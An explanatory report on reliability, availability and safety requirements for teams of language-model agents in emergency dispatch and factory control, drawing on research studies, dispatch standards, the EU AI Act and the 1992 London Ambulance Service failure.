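# Teams of AI agents in emergency response, manufacturing and urban planning: safety and reliability requirements

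## What agent teams are and what reliability means for them

An AI agent is software that observes a situation, chooses an action and carries it out through tools, such as by querying a database, sending a message or commanding a machine. An agent team is two or more agents that divide a task and exchange information or instructions as they work. Most agents today rely on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to follow instructions in ordinary language. Researchers and companies have proposed agent teams for emergency dispatch, factory control and city planning, and have begun testing them. In all three fields, a wrong action can injure people or lead to an expensive mistake that is hard to reverse, so whoever specifies or approves a team needs to know how it divides the work and what it must do to count as reliable.

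### How an agent acts

A language model on its own produces only text. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it tools and writing the code that connects the model to them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, calls this code "scaffolding".

*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) describes a small simulated factory, modelled on a real demonstration line, in which a language model operates machines through tool calls. Each machine offers a few functions, such as moving a plate or inserting a block. A small server program for each machine gives the model each function's name, description and required inputs. The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request to run one of these functions. The server runs the function, the scaffolding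 adds the result to the text that the model reads next, and the cycle repeats until the model replies in plain text instead of a tool call.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the same cycle as three equations:

aₜ = π(hₜ),  oₜ = E(aₜ),  hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

Here h is the record of the agent's actions and their results so far, π is the decision function that the language model supplies, a is the tool call it selects, E is the environment, o is the result that comes back, and f appends the newest action and result to the record. The agent's choice depends only on h, so if a machine returns "success" when nothing moved, the false report enters h and every later choice depends on it.

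Köhle and colleagues limit this exposure with two ordinary programs. One keeps an up-to-date record of the factory (where each plate is, which stretch of belt is occupied) and puts it at the start of the model's input before every choice. The other removes from the tool list any operation physically impossible at that moment, such as inspecting a plate not yet in the inspection station.

### Three ways to organise the work

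The simulated factory has a hexagonal conveyor belt with a station on each side: a plate dispenser, two assembly stations, quality inspection, recycling and delivery. Suppose a customer orders one plate with five wooden blocks, three of a kind stocked only at the first assembly station and two of a kind stocked only at the second. The plate has to leave the dispenser, collect its blocks at both assembly stations, pass inspection and go out on the delivery vehicle. Köhle and colleagues count at least 20 tool calls for an order like this.

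A single agent can do all of it. It has every tool, and its instructions describe the whole layout and the order. It requests a plate, moves the belt step by step, loads the plate into the first station, inserts three blocks, unloads, and continues to delivery. It keeps every result in one history, so no information is lost in a handover. But that history keeps growing, so the researchers had to allow this agent a much longer one and remove old factory snapshots to keep it from overflowing.

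In a team with a coordinator and specialists, several agents share the same order. The coordinator assigns tasks to the others, keeps track of the whole job and, in this factory, also drives the belt. Each of the six specialists has the tools for one station. The coordinator messages the dispenser agent, waits for its reply, moves the plate to the first assembly station and tells the agent there which three blocks to insert. That agent makes its own tool calls and reports back in a sentence or two. The coordinator then moves the plate on, and if the inspection agent reports a defect, the coordinator decides to send the plate to recycling. The coordinator sees each specialist's closing report and the factory snapshot, but not the individual steps. *InconLens* (2026), a study of tools for diagnosing agent behaviour, describes this centralised design as one of the most widely used in practice.

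In a peer-to-peer team, no agent coordinates the others or manages the order from start to finish. Each agent has only its own part of the order, a short list of peers it may message, and control of the belt at its own edge. The dispenser agent starts production on its own, puts the plate on the belt, moves it towards its neighbour and sends that neighbour a message. The first assembly agent inserts its three blocks and passes the plate and message along, the second does the same with its two, and the handovers continue until delivery.

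Terms vary between authors. Köhle and colleagues call the single agent "monolithic" and the coordinator an "orchestrator", while Kim and colleagues use the terms centralised and decentralised systems. They also include a hybrid, in which specialists answer to a coordinator but can message one another, and an "independent" design, in which agents work in isolation and a program merges their outputs. The independent design is not a team in the sense used here, because its agents exchange nothing.

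Any team that acts in the physical world produces a joint plan, which is the set of actions its agents intend to take, with their order and timing. A coordinator may write this plan down in one place, but in a peer-to-peer team it may exist only as each agent's own intended actions, which makes it harder to inspect before the agents act.

A team of agents can perform better or worse than a single agent. Kim and colleagues measured results ranging from an 80.8% improvement to a 70.0% loss, depending on the task and the team's structure. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Ustun argues that single agents hit fundamental limits on complex problems, but he directs a laboratory that builds agent teams, and his essay reports no measurements.

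### From fixed protocols to free-form instructions

Dividing work among software agents is decades older than language models. In 1980 the computer scientist Reid Smith described the Contract Net Protocol, in which one program announces a job, others bid for it, and the first awards the contract. Factory researchers readily adopted the idea because an agent representing an order can request a free machine to drill a part, and agents representing the machines can reply with a time and a price. Disaster researchers tested agents in RoboCup Rescue, a simulation competition prompted by the 1995 Kobe earthquake, in which fire, ambulance and police agents work through a damaged city with limited communication. Standards bodies defined the types of message agents could exchange. Programmers mostly wrote the agents' rules by hand, so an engineer could, in principle, list what an agent might do in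 response to each message.

Köhle and colleagues point out, however, that a conventional scheduler can recover only from conditions its programmers anticipated, and a machine that reports success without doing anything is hard to anticipate. An agent with a language model can take an order in ordinary language, compare the factory's expected and actual states, and try another route without a rule for that particular fault. *Agent Manufacturing* (2026) lists faster reconfiguration after a disturbance among the benefits and opaque chains of decisions among the drawbacks.

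The other drawback is unpredictability. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, a book chapter on the reliability of AI agents, note that outputs vary between repeated runs of the same task. They attribute this to random sampling in the model, vague instructions, and tools such as search engines, whose results can change between runs. Some of the variation is deliberate. Köhle and colleagues set their model's "temperature", which controls how random its choices are, to 0.3 instead of 0 so that repeated runs would explore different ways to recover from a fault. Adding agents does not seem to solve the problem. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares configurations of one to seven agents on command-line computer tasks, and in every configuration, fewer than half of the solved tasks were solved consistently from run to run. These were office-style tasks, so the figure itself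 may not carry over to dispatch or machine control.

Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether reliability findings from earlier multi-agent systems apply to agents that use language models. People writing requirements for agent teams can probably use the older field's vocabulary, but they should be more cautious about using its failure rates.

### Reliability, availability and safety

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 reference paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes reliability, availability and safety, which are used interchangeably in everyday speech. Reliability is continuity of correct service, meaning that the system keeps doing its task. Availability is readiness for correct service, meaning that the system can be used when someone needs it. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment.

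A system can have one of these properties without the others. A controller that halts a factory robot whenever two sensors disagree is safe but unavailable if the sensors disagree every morning, because the halted robot can't injure anyone but can't produce anything either. A dispatch system that answers every call immediately and sends one ambulance in ten to the wrong street is available but unreliable. A system that always sends the nearest ambulance, as specified, is reliable but can still be unsafe, because it may leave a district without cover just before someone there has a cardiac arrest. Avižienis and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to a fault in the specification, which did not adequately describe what the system was for.

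The standard ISO 8402, as quoted by Xing and Lin, defines reliability as the ability to perform a required function under given conditions and for a stated period. This definition is more useful than a general one for writing testable requirements, which must specify all three parts. "The agents assign ambulances reliably" is too vague to test. A testable requirement could begin with "the agents assign a suitable ambulance to the correct address, at up to 40 calls a minute with one data centre down, over a year", but it would also need a tolerable failure rate. Xing and Lin add that the "required function" is broader for an agent than for other items, because it includes planning, keeping to the goal and interacting safely with other agents. They also warn that a team can produce a harmful result even when each agent behaves as intended, so reliability figures for the individual agents are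 not enough to determine the reliability of the team.

Part of the reason is that failures spread from one component to another. In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, a fault is a cause (a worn sensor, a mistaken instruction), an error is the wrong state it produces inside the system, and a failure occurs when the service itself goes wrong. When one component fails, its failure becomes a new fault for the component that depends on it. In an agent team, for example, the inspection agent's mistaken "pass" becomes bad input for the delivery agent.

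Safety engineers start by identifying hazards, which are system states that can lead to harm, such as a robot arm moving while a person stands within reach or a district having no ambulance. For each hazard, they look for a safe state, which the system can enter and hold after a failure without causing harm. A robot arm can enter a safe state by stopping, but stopping ambulance dispatch is itself a hazard because calls keep coming. Dispatch therefore has to be fail-operational, meaning it can keep the essential service going after a failure, perhaps in a reduced form such as a human dispatcher with a radio and a map.

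None of this helps if nobody notices the failure. A silent fault is one in which a component reports success although nothing, or the wrong thing, happened. Köhle and colleagues built two into their simulation: an assembly station that confirms each insertion but places no blocks, and a stretch of belt that confirms each move but leaves the plate where it was. The agents could find the faults only by checking a report against other evidence, such as the inspection result or the plate's position. (Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a system that gives no output at all. Their term for a failure without a warning is "unsignaled".)

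Shared faults undermine the case for a team more than any others. A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause makes several components fail at once. Suppose two checking agents each miss one bad plan in a hundred. If their misses are independent, one bad plan in ten thousand gets past both. If they run on the same model and miss the same plans, the second check adds nothing, and one in a hundred still gets through. Bengio and colleagues expect such correlated failures among agents that share a base model or tools, though they add that evidence from deployed systems is still limited. Köhle and colleagues' factory could fail this way because its agents, up to seven of them, all run on the same language model and the same graphics processor and pass messages through one broker.

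Older safety-critical industries quantify such risks. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly, and the standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SIL) for it, each with a maximum rate of dangerous failure. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Much of the assurance therefore has to come from outside the language model. A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler component that watches the agents' actions and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. Formal verification checks mathematically that every behaviour of a model of the system satisfies a stated rule. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the whole system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

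### Why these three sectors, and how they differ

Unlike agents writing a report, agents in emergency response, manufacturing and urban planning share physical resources such as ambulances, conveyor belts and land. One agent's sensible choice can therefore interfere with another's, and the outcome affects people who had no part in the decision. The survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) observes that errors can accumulate as an agent repeats its cycle and that its actions may be irreversible. The sectors differ greatly in how much time there is to catch an error and what happens if everything stops in the meantime.

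| Sector | Time to act | Is stopping safe? | Can an error be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency response | Seconds to minutes | No: calls go unanswered | Rarely: lost minutes stay lost |
| Manufacturing | Fractions of a second for machine protection, minutes for rescheduling | Usually, but some processes need a controlled shutdown | Scrapped parts, yes; injuries, no |
| Urban planning | Months to years | Usually, at the cost of delay | On paper, yes; after construction, seldom and at great expense |

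The rows describe typical cases, so whoever writes the requirements should classify each function separately. A city's traffic signals operate in seconds, for example, while its land-use plan takes years. An abrupt stop can wreck some factory equipment, such as a glass furnace. Slow decisions can also be unsafe. A planning team has months to catch a wrong assumption about flooding, but if nobody does, the error may stay hidden until the houses are built and the river floods.

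## Setting the requirements for emergency response

Emergency call centres already use AI, mostly for non-urgent work. Agent teams that would triage callers, assign ambulances or assess a flooded district exist only as proposals and simulations. Live experience therefore comes from single assistants with a human dispatcher close by, and it offers little evidence about how a team of agents would handle dispatch.

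### What centres use today

In Snohomish County, Washington, a virtual assistant named Ava answers the non-emergency line, which takes calls such as noise complaints and reports of fireworks. Ava transfers any emergencies to a human dispatcher. KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls* reports that Ava has answered more than 220,000 calls since 2024 and that callers used to wait 10 to 15 minutes. In Utah, 24 of the state's 28 centres use similar software, according to FOX 13's *New AI system to field non-emergency calls in the Salt Lake Valley*. Westcomm Regional Dispatch in Massachusetts is introducing such software in phases, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026).

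AI on emergency lines mostly helps the call-taker. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), lists live transcription, translation and alerts triggered by keywords. Snohomish County is piloting a second assistant, Cora, which logs notes and addresses during real 911 calls and shows the dispatcher reference material.

The number of centres using such tools is uncertain. Carey's *Survey* (2026) reported that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a December 2026 survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. That figure includes both centres that rely on AI every day and centres that are still comparing products. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* cites a different survey, in which 42% was instead the share of centres that were not yet using AI but wanted to. Of the centres in that survey that had adopted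 AI, one in four used real-time transcription, 19% used translation and 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants.

None of these products is an agent team, and nobody quoted in these reports claims that software sends ambulances by itself. Police chief Christopher Ramos writes in *Governing AI in emergency communications* that AI dispatch of emergencies "is not here yet". Respondents to the December survey wanted AI to start with routine tasks and broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff.

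Even the routine use needs a safety requirement. KIRO 7 reports how many calls Ava handled, but not how many emergencies it failed to recognise. A buyer should ask for that number first, then set limits on the share of emergencies missed and the time before transfer.

### What the studies tested

Researchers have proposed agents for most of the remaining work, including triage, logistics, damage assessment and search by several drones with an operator's approval. For example, *Potential of LLMs in Supporting Call-taking Processes of Emergency Dispatch Centers* uses GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate emergency call transcripts by how critical the patient's condition is. Two other studies come closer to a working team of agents.

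*DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) simulates emergency calls in which one agent plays the caller and another plays the dispatcher. Its reference collection covers 32 types of complaint, such as chest pain or a fall, and lists the usual symptoms and the instructions to give for each. For every simulated call, a language model turns details from a hospital records database into a background story and picks one of six caller types, including a bystander, a relative and someone who speaks little of the dispatcher's language. After each turn, a classifier picks the most likely complaint or records that it has too little information. The software then adds the matching protocol to the dispatcher agent's instructions. The dispatcher agent can also call on police, fire or other services, although in this study a language model generated their replies.

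Four physicians rated 100 simulated calls, including 20 that all four assessed. The dispatcher agent contacted the correct other services in 94% of cases, told the caller to ring back if necessary in 97%, and gave advice in 91% of the cases that needed it. The article names the underlying language model only in its supplement and does not compare alternative models.

These results are good for a training simulator, the use Li and colleagues put first, but they are weak evidence for live dispatch. If the 94% reflects one verdict per call, sampling error alone means the true rate of wrong or missing contacts could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. The Salt Lake Valley centre takes roughly 500,000 calls a year, excluding its non-emergency line, and a 6% error rate would affect about 30,000 of them. The physicians also differed significantly on this measure, and no professional dispatcher took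 part.

The simulated caller is a further weakness. It drew on the same reference collection and real 911 transcripts as the dispatcher agent, so a symptom missing from the collection would probably be missing from both the caller's story and the dispatcher's questions. The reported response time of 1.8 seconds for life-threatening calls is based on a count of utterances, so it does not measure how long the software takes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation lacks background noise and extreme distress, and their review of failed calls found overloaded questioning and premature classification. The study did not test the system with real callers, with several emergencies that needed the same ambulance at once, or with dispatches that a crew had to carry out.

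*DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests planning after a disaster. A model reads a request in ordinary language, such as one to assess flood damage from satellite images and rainfall data, and must write a plan using a set of 26 specialised tools. Many of the tools sound alike but need different inputs, such as one that detects objects in fog and another that detects them in low light. The plan must name the right tool at every step, give it the right inputs and pass each result to the right later step. Although Chen and colleagues call this multi-agent planning, a single model writes each plan, so the benchmark mainly tests the work of a coordinator.

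The tests covered 14 models, 233 tasks and five planning methods, which ranged from writing the whole plan in one go to searching through many candidate plans. The best combination, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with a search over alternatives, produced a fully correct plan for 73.4% of tasks. GPT-5.4 reached 65.7% at best, and the smallest model tested, Ministral-3B, reached 36.9%. Models released since these tests in spring 2026 would probably score higher. Three of the detailed findings matter more for requirements than the ranking does.

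Accuracy fell steeply as plans got longer. Gemini's accuracy was nearly perfect on one-step plans but only about 53% to 61% on four-step plans. If each step had succeeded independently 97% of the time, four-step plans would have succeeded about 89% of the time. A supplier's success rate on single steps can therefore badly overstate how well a team will handle a whole response.

Choosing the right tools was easier than connecting them. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote the whole plan at once, it picked the correct sequence of tools in 60.9% of tasks, but only 38.6% of its plans were correct in every detail. A reviewer who checked only the list of tools would have approved many plans that could not run as written.

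Finally, an emergency service should require a full retest after any change to the model or its instructions, even one that looks like an improvement. When Chen and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason in writing before giving its plan, its accuracy dropped from 57.9% to 36.1%, mostly because it filled in the tools' inputs wrongly.

The scoring counts a workable plan as wrong if it differs from the reference, so the figures may understate what the models can do. But nobody executed the plans, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a tool returns a false result, whether the model notices, or whether the plan still works when new information arrives. Only three of the 233 tasks needed five or more steps, and a real flood response would surely need many more.

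### Response times and availability

Existing standards for call centres provide the first time limits. The 2020 call-processing standard from the US National Emergency Number Association (NENA) requires a centre to answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds and recommends answering 95% within 20 seconds. The National Fire Protection Association's NFPA 1225 (2022 edition) uses the same answering times and also limits processing time for the highest-priority events, requiring the centre to begin alerting responders within 60 seconds in 90% of cases. Local rules can differ, so a contract should name the standard and the edition.

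Software can meet the answering target fairly easily because it can pick up many lines at once, but the 60-second target is harder to meet. Suppose a triage agent, a mapping agent and an allocation agent work in sequence, and each queries a language model twice, at four seconds per query. They use 24 seconds before any person has looked at the result, not counting the time the caller needs to speak.

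Average times also don't show how often the team runs late. If each of those six model calls has a 5% chance of running badly late, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The team would then miss a 90% target even though each model call is on time 95% of the time. The requirement should therefore cover the whole sequence, from answering the emergency call to alerting the ambulance station, including the human approval, and it should apply at the busiest hour the centre expects.

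NENA's guidance on the internet-based networks that carry emergency calls sets an availability target of 99.999%, which allows a little over five minutes of downtime a year. Many dispatch systems fall far short of this target. In Mark43's *New 2025 U.S. Public Safety Trends Report* (2025), 54% of first responders said that software updates typically made their dispatch system unavailable for more than 10 hours a year, or less than 99.89% availability. Mark43 has an interest in that finding because it sells replacement systems, but even much less downtime would miss the target.

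An agent team adds components that can fail, including the hosted language model and the connection to it. If the service needs all of its components at once, its availability is the product of their individual availabilities. A model service that works 99.9% of the time would by itself cause almost nine hours of downtime a year at the centre.

The centre can still reach 99.999% if it applies the target to the emergency service as a whole and has people ready to take over. If the agents are unavailable 0.1% of the time and the manual fallback fails 1% of the times it is needed, callers are without service 0.001% of the time. This calculation assumes that the switch is immediate and that no single failure, such as the loss of a shared power supply, telephone exchange or network link, disables both the agents and the fallback.

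### Conflicting information and divided command

Dispatchers rarely have complete and consistent information. Two callers who name different junctions may be reporting one crash or two. Wrongly merging the reports leaves one group of patients without an ambulance, while treating one crash as two may send two ambulances to the same place. The first error is usually worse, so the AI team should keep both incidents open until a crew or a dispatcher rules one out. Sensors such as gunshot detectors add reports that may be false. Attackers can also flood the lines with calls, and Intrado (2026), which supplies emergency call technology, warns that AI is now helping them do it.

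A disaster often disables the network just as calls increase. Every address, vehicle position and crew status should therefore carry its source and the time someone last confirmed it. After a set period without confirmation, the agents must treat the value as unknown. Crews that lose contact should have a standing rule, for example to finish the current job and then report by voice radio. When the connection returns, the agents must update their record before they assign that crew again.

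Several agencies may respond to the same incident, and each may bring its own agents. The Incident Command System, the common method US agencies use to organise a response, gives every person one supervisor and has the leaders of different agencies agree on one set of objectives. The equivalent rule for agents is that only one person or agent has authority to assign each vehicle or crew at any moment, and a transfer of that authority takes effect only when the receiving side confirms it. Without this rule, a fire service's agent and an ambulance service's agent could each make a sensible plan that uses the same rescue truck.

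A named person also has to settle conflicts that the agents cannot. Intrado, a supplier, goes further and holds that no AI system may dispatch resources or close an incident without explicit human authorisation. Getting that authorisation uses some of the 60 seconds.

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes an architecture with human checkpoints, where the software pauses until a person gives permission or information. An unanswered request can wait in an office application, but in dispatch, a pause that nobody notices has the same effect as a lost call. Each checkpoint therefore needs a time limit, after which the request goes to a second dispatcher with an alarm.

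### Why stopping is not a safe state

Dispatch has to be fail-operational, because calls keep coming and ambulances already on the road still need instructions. A respondent to a 2025 survey of 911 staff, quoted by Police1, said, "There is no pause button in 911." If the agents fail, the safe state is therefore a reduced service run by people.

People can run it only if they have the necessary information. A fallback must preserve at least the following:

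- every open call, with its address, callback number, priority and time of arrival
- every crew's last confirmed position and current job
- decisions in progress, such as an ambulance proposed but not yet sent
- a way to reach callers, crews and hospitals that does not depend on the failed system

The centre could print this list every few minutes or copy it to a separate computer. An automatic copy that the agents maintain is less safe, because an error in their record would also appear in the fallback.

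The fallback also needs enough trained people. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) gives the service's volume as 1.6 million calls a year, an average of three a minute, and the outage came on one of the busiest nights of the year. The service's contingency plans often rely on help from other ambulance services, but if they all used the same supplier's agents, one faulty update could disable them all at once. Staff who work with agents every day will also lose practice at choosing which ambulance to send, so the requirement should include regular drills at realistic call volumes.

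### The London Ambulance failure of 1992

The same London service provides the best-documented example of dispatch software failing in use. The software used no language models, but many of its faults would be just as dangerous in an agent team. An independent team under Don Page wrote the main account, South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993).

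On 26 October 1992, the service put a £1.5 million computer-aided dispatch system into full use. The software was meant to track each ambulance by radio, find the most suitable one for a call and send instructions to a terminal in the vehicle. On the same day, managers rearranged the control room and removed the paper records. Staff sat in unfamiliar places, away from the colleagues they used to solve problems with.

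The inquiry team found that the software needed almost perfect information about where each ambulance was and what it was doing, but did not get it. Radio messages failed to arrive, crews under pressure pressed the wrong buttons or pressed them in the wrong order, and some crews took a different vehicle from the one assigned. The computer's record became increasingly inaccurate, and the software kept using it to choose ambulances.

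Several effects then reinforced one another. The software sent two ambulances to one patient and distant ambulances to others. It also produced a warning for every mismatch, faster than staff could deal with them. Older warnings scrolled off the screen, unresolved ones generated more, and the system slowed down. Patients who had waited too long called again, and staff could not always tell that these were repeat calls. Frustrated crews used the voice radio more and the terminals less, which made the record even worse. The Independent reported that calls disappeared and some ambulances took several hours to arrive.

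Early explanations blamed demand. The Health Secretary told Parliament that exceptional circumstances had caused the breakdown (Hansard, 1992), and Tech Monitor reported 600 calls above the usual 2,300 or so. The inquiry team concluded that the increase came largely from duplicate calls and from people calling back about late ambulances. The failure therefore caused most of the extra demand. Testing an agent team with a fixed list of calls will miss this effect, because delays in the test don't generate more calls.

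In the early afternoon of 27 October, the service returned to a partly manual method. The computer still recorded calls, but staff printed the details and chose the ambulances themselves. Response times improved. BTW Media's summary of the inquiry stresses that the computer had run as designed on those two days and had not failed in a narrow technical sense, but that the design did not suit the conditions.

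The technical failure came shortly after two in the morning on 4 November. About three weeks earlier, a programmer had left in code that used a little of the server's memory each time an ambulance set out and never released it. When the memory ran out, the system locked up. A backup server should have taken over, but the designers had planned the changeover for a control room without printers, and nobody had properly tested it. Staff went back to paper, telephone and radio. The harm was limited because few calls came in at that hour.

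The Independent reported that union representatives said the October failure had caused deaths, and that the service had to give evidence at more than 20 coroners' courts in the following months. Neither the union claim nor the court appearances prove that a late ambulance killed a particular patient. The Health Secretary spoke of "failures on all sides" when presenting the inquiry's findings to Parliament (Hansard, 1993).

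| Fault | What it led to | Requirement that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing vehicle data | Duplicate and distant ambulances | Treat unconfirmed data as unknown, and test with lost and false messages |
| More warnings than staff could clear | Missed warnings and a slower system | Meet the 60-second target at peak load, with real operators |
| Repeat calls that staff could not match | Longer queues and more delay | Test with simulated callers who ring again when help is late |
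| New room layout without paper records | Fewer chances to notice and correct errors | Keep a manual method that staff have practised |
| Code that gradually used up memory | The crash of 4 November | Run the system continuously for longer than the planned time between restarts |
| Untested backup server | No automatic takeover | Test the fallback in the arrangement that is actually in use |

A specification for agents should give the most attention to the first row. Language-model agents depend on their record in the same way, and they can write a plausible explanation for a choice based on an incorrect ambulance position. A dispatcher who reads only the explanation might not notice the error, so the screen should show the age and source of the ambulance's position next to the recommendation.

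### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, some of these requirements will become law. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk. Annex III includes systems intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, to set dispatch priorities, or to triage emergency patients. An agent team that recommends which ambulance to send would count as high-risk even if a dispatcher approves every recommendation, because the Act covers setting priorities as well as dispatch.

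Supporting tools are harder to classify. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, provided that they do not profile people and pose no significant risk. The supplier must document why the exemption applies. Plain transcription might qualify. An assistant that decides which callers to transfer from a non-emergency line is more doubtful, because it has to recognise emergencies. A European centre that buys such an assistant would be prudent to treat it as high-risk.

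The supplier of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation and build in automatic logs. The system must also reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act sets no figures for these, so a centre has to write its own time and availability targets into the contract. For emergency dispatch, the supplier can generally carry out the required conformity assessment itself, so an outside body may not have examined the system.

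The emergency service must also assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. A public body must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use. If a serious incident occurs, the service must inform the supplier, and the supplier reports it to the authorities, within 10 days at most if someone has died.

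The Act's rule on human oversight is awkward to apply to dispatch. It requires a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. In an emergency centre, stopping the system is safe only if staff can take over the open calls at once, so a supplier cannot meet the rule through software alone. The centre has to provide the staff, keep a current list of calls and practise the takeover.

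These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for emergency call evaluation and dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. The Act as adopted also gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to bring their existing high-risk systems into compliance, so some older dispatch software may remain in use for years without meeting the new rules.

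## Setting the requirements for manufacturing

Unlike a dispatch centre, a factory can usually stop. If a robot or conveyor halts in time, an agent's bad decision leads to scrapped parts and lost production instead of an injury. The requirements for a team of agents in a factory therefore start with the equipment for stopping machines, which has to work whatever the agents decide.

### What agent teams would do in a factory

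Agents would schedule which machine makes which part, and when. They would reroute work after a fault, for example by sending parts to a second drilling machine when the first breaks down. They would also reprogram machines for small batches. Köhle and colleagues note that factories are moving towards smaller batches and more customised products, which means frequent reprogramming.

So far, researchers have mostly built industrial agents that use language models or similar large pre-trained models to assist users. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 publications on such agents. Of these systems, 71 were meant at least partly to assist users, while 23 controlled equipment, 15 planned and 11 scheduled. Planning made up only 6.5% of the purposes in this review, compared with 35.6% in an earlier review of conventional industrial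 software. Henkel and colleagues suggest that invented facts and unstable outputs may explain the drop.

They also conclude that conventional algorithms are still better at well-defined calculations such as scheduling and path planning. A specification can therefore split the work between agents and conventional programs. An agent could read the message "the Hamburg order has to leave by noon", turn it into a deadline and pass it to an ordinary scheduling program, which finds a timetable within every machine's capacity. The buyer can require that program to produce or check every schedule before it reaches the machines.

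### Trials on real machines

A few teams of agents have run physical equipment. Yuchen Xia's dissertation at the University of Stuttgart, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), describes agents that planned and controlled production on a real modular line. An agent represented each of the line's modules, which handled transport, production, testing and storage. A digital twin, which is a software model that stays linked to the equipment, connected the agents to the machines. It described the state of the line to the agents in text and turned their choices into commands. The trial, which Xia calls a first proof of concept, shows that agents can run such a line, but not that they can run it reliably for a year.

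Köhle and colleagues cite two more physical trials. In one, by Zhao and colleagues, agents for individual machines on a real shop floor negotiated in ordinary language over which machine should take a job. In the other, by Hofmann and colleagues, a language model operated real machines through tool calls. Other demonstrations ran only in simulation, including Lim and colleagues' team for computer-controlled machine tools, a factory model by the automation company SUPCON, and Köhle and colleagues' own hexagonal line.

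Regular production use is harder to find. Henkel and colleagues placed each system on the nine-level technology readiness scale, which runs from basic principles (level 1) to systems proven in operation (level 9). They put 66 of the 88 at levels 4 to 6, meaning laboratory prototypes and early demonstrations, and only eight at levels 7 to 9. Even those eight may not be in everyday factory use, because level 7 is still a prototype and the review also covers power grids and computer networks. Only 19 of the 88 publications concerned production and manufacturing control.

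No published research appears to confirm that a team of language-model agents runs a production line in regular service. Some such lines may exist, since companies often keep working systems confidential and Henkel and colleagues' literature search dates from September 2025. Older agent teams with hand-written rules did reach production. DaimlerChrysler, for example, used one on a cylinder-head line in Stuttgart around 2000. A supplier that claims production experience should therefore say which kind of agent it means and name a site the buyer can visit.

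### The layers of factory control

Engineers commonly use the Purdue Model to divide a factory's computers into levels, from those that control the machinery at the bottom to those used to plan production at the top. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies, lists examples of AI at each level. (Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment.) The document gives no response times, so the table gives typical engineering values.

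| Layer | What it does | Typical response time | AI uses the agencies list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business systems (levels 4 and 5) | Take orders, buy materials, promise delivery dates | Hours to weeks | Language models and agents that improve workflows |
| Site-wide supervision (level 3) | Assigns jobs to machines, keeps production records | Minutes to hours | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
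| Line supervision (level 2) | Shows operators the state of a line, starts and stops its steps | Seconds to minutes | Early signs of equipment faults |
| Local controllers (level 1) | Run each machine's sequence | 1 to 100 milliseconds | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or help hold a known safe state |
| Field devices (level 0) | Measure and move things | Milliseconds or less | A source of data for training models |
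| Protective functions (separate from the levels above) | Stop dangerous movement | Tens of milliseconds to react, often a few tenths of a second to stop | None listed separately |

A local controller reads its sensors, calculates its outputs and repeats the cycle many times a second. A protective function works similarly but with more checking. When someone breaks the beams of a light curtain, for example, a safety controller cuts power to the robot's motors without waiting for the production software. The emergency stop is also separate from that software, but it works only if a person sees the danger and reaches the button in time, so designers treat it as a backup for guards and light curtains.

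According to the CISA guidance, language models typically belong in the business systems at levels 4 and 5, possibly working on data exported from the factory network. An agent team that assigns jobs would operate at level 3, and one that moves plates along a belt would operate at level 2 or just above the controllers. Both teams would be closer to the machinery than is typical in the guidance, so a specification should state which levels the agents may read and which level they may write to.

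### Why an agent cannot be the protective function

Timing alone rules it out for most machines. Suppose a robot takes half a second to stop after someone breaks a light curtain, including the electronics' reaction time. Machine designers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so the curtain must stand at least 0.8 metres from the danger, plus an allowance for reaching through the beams.

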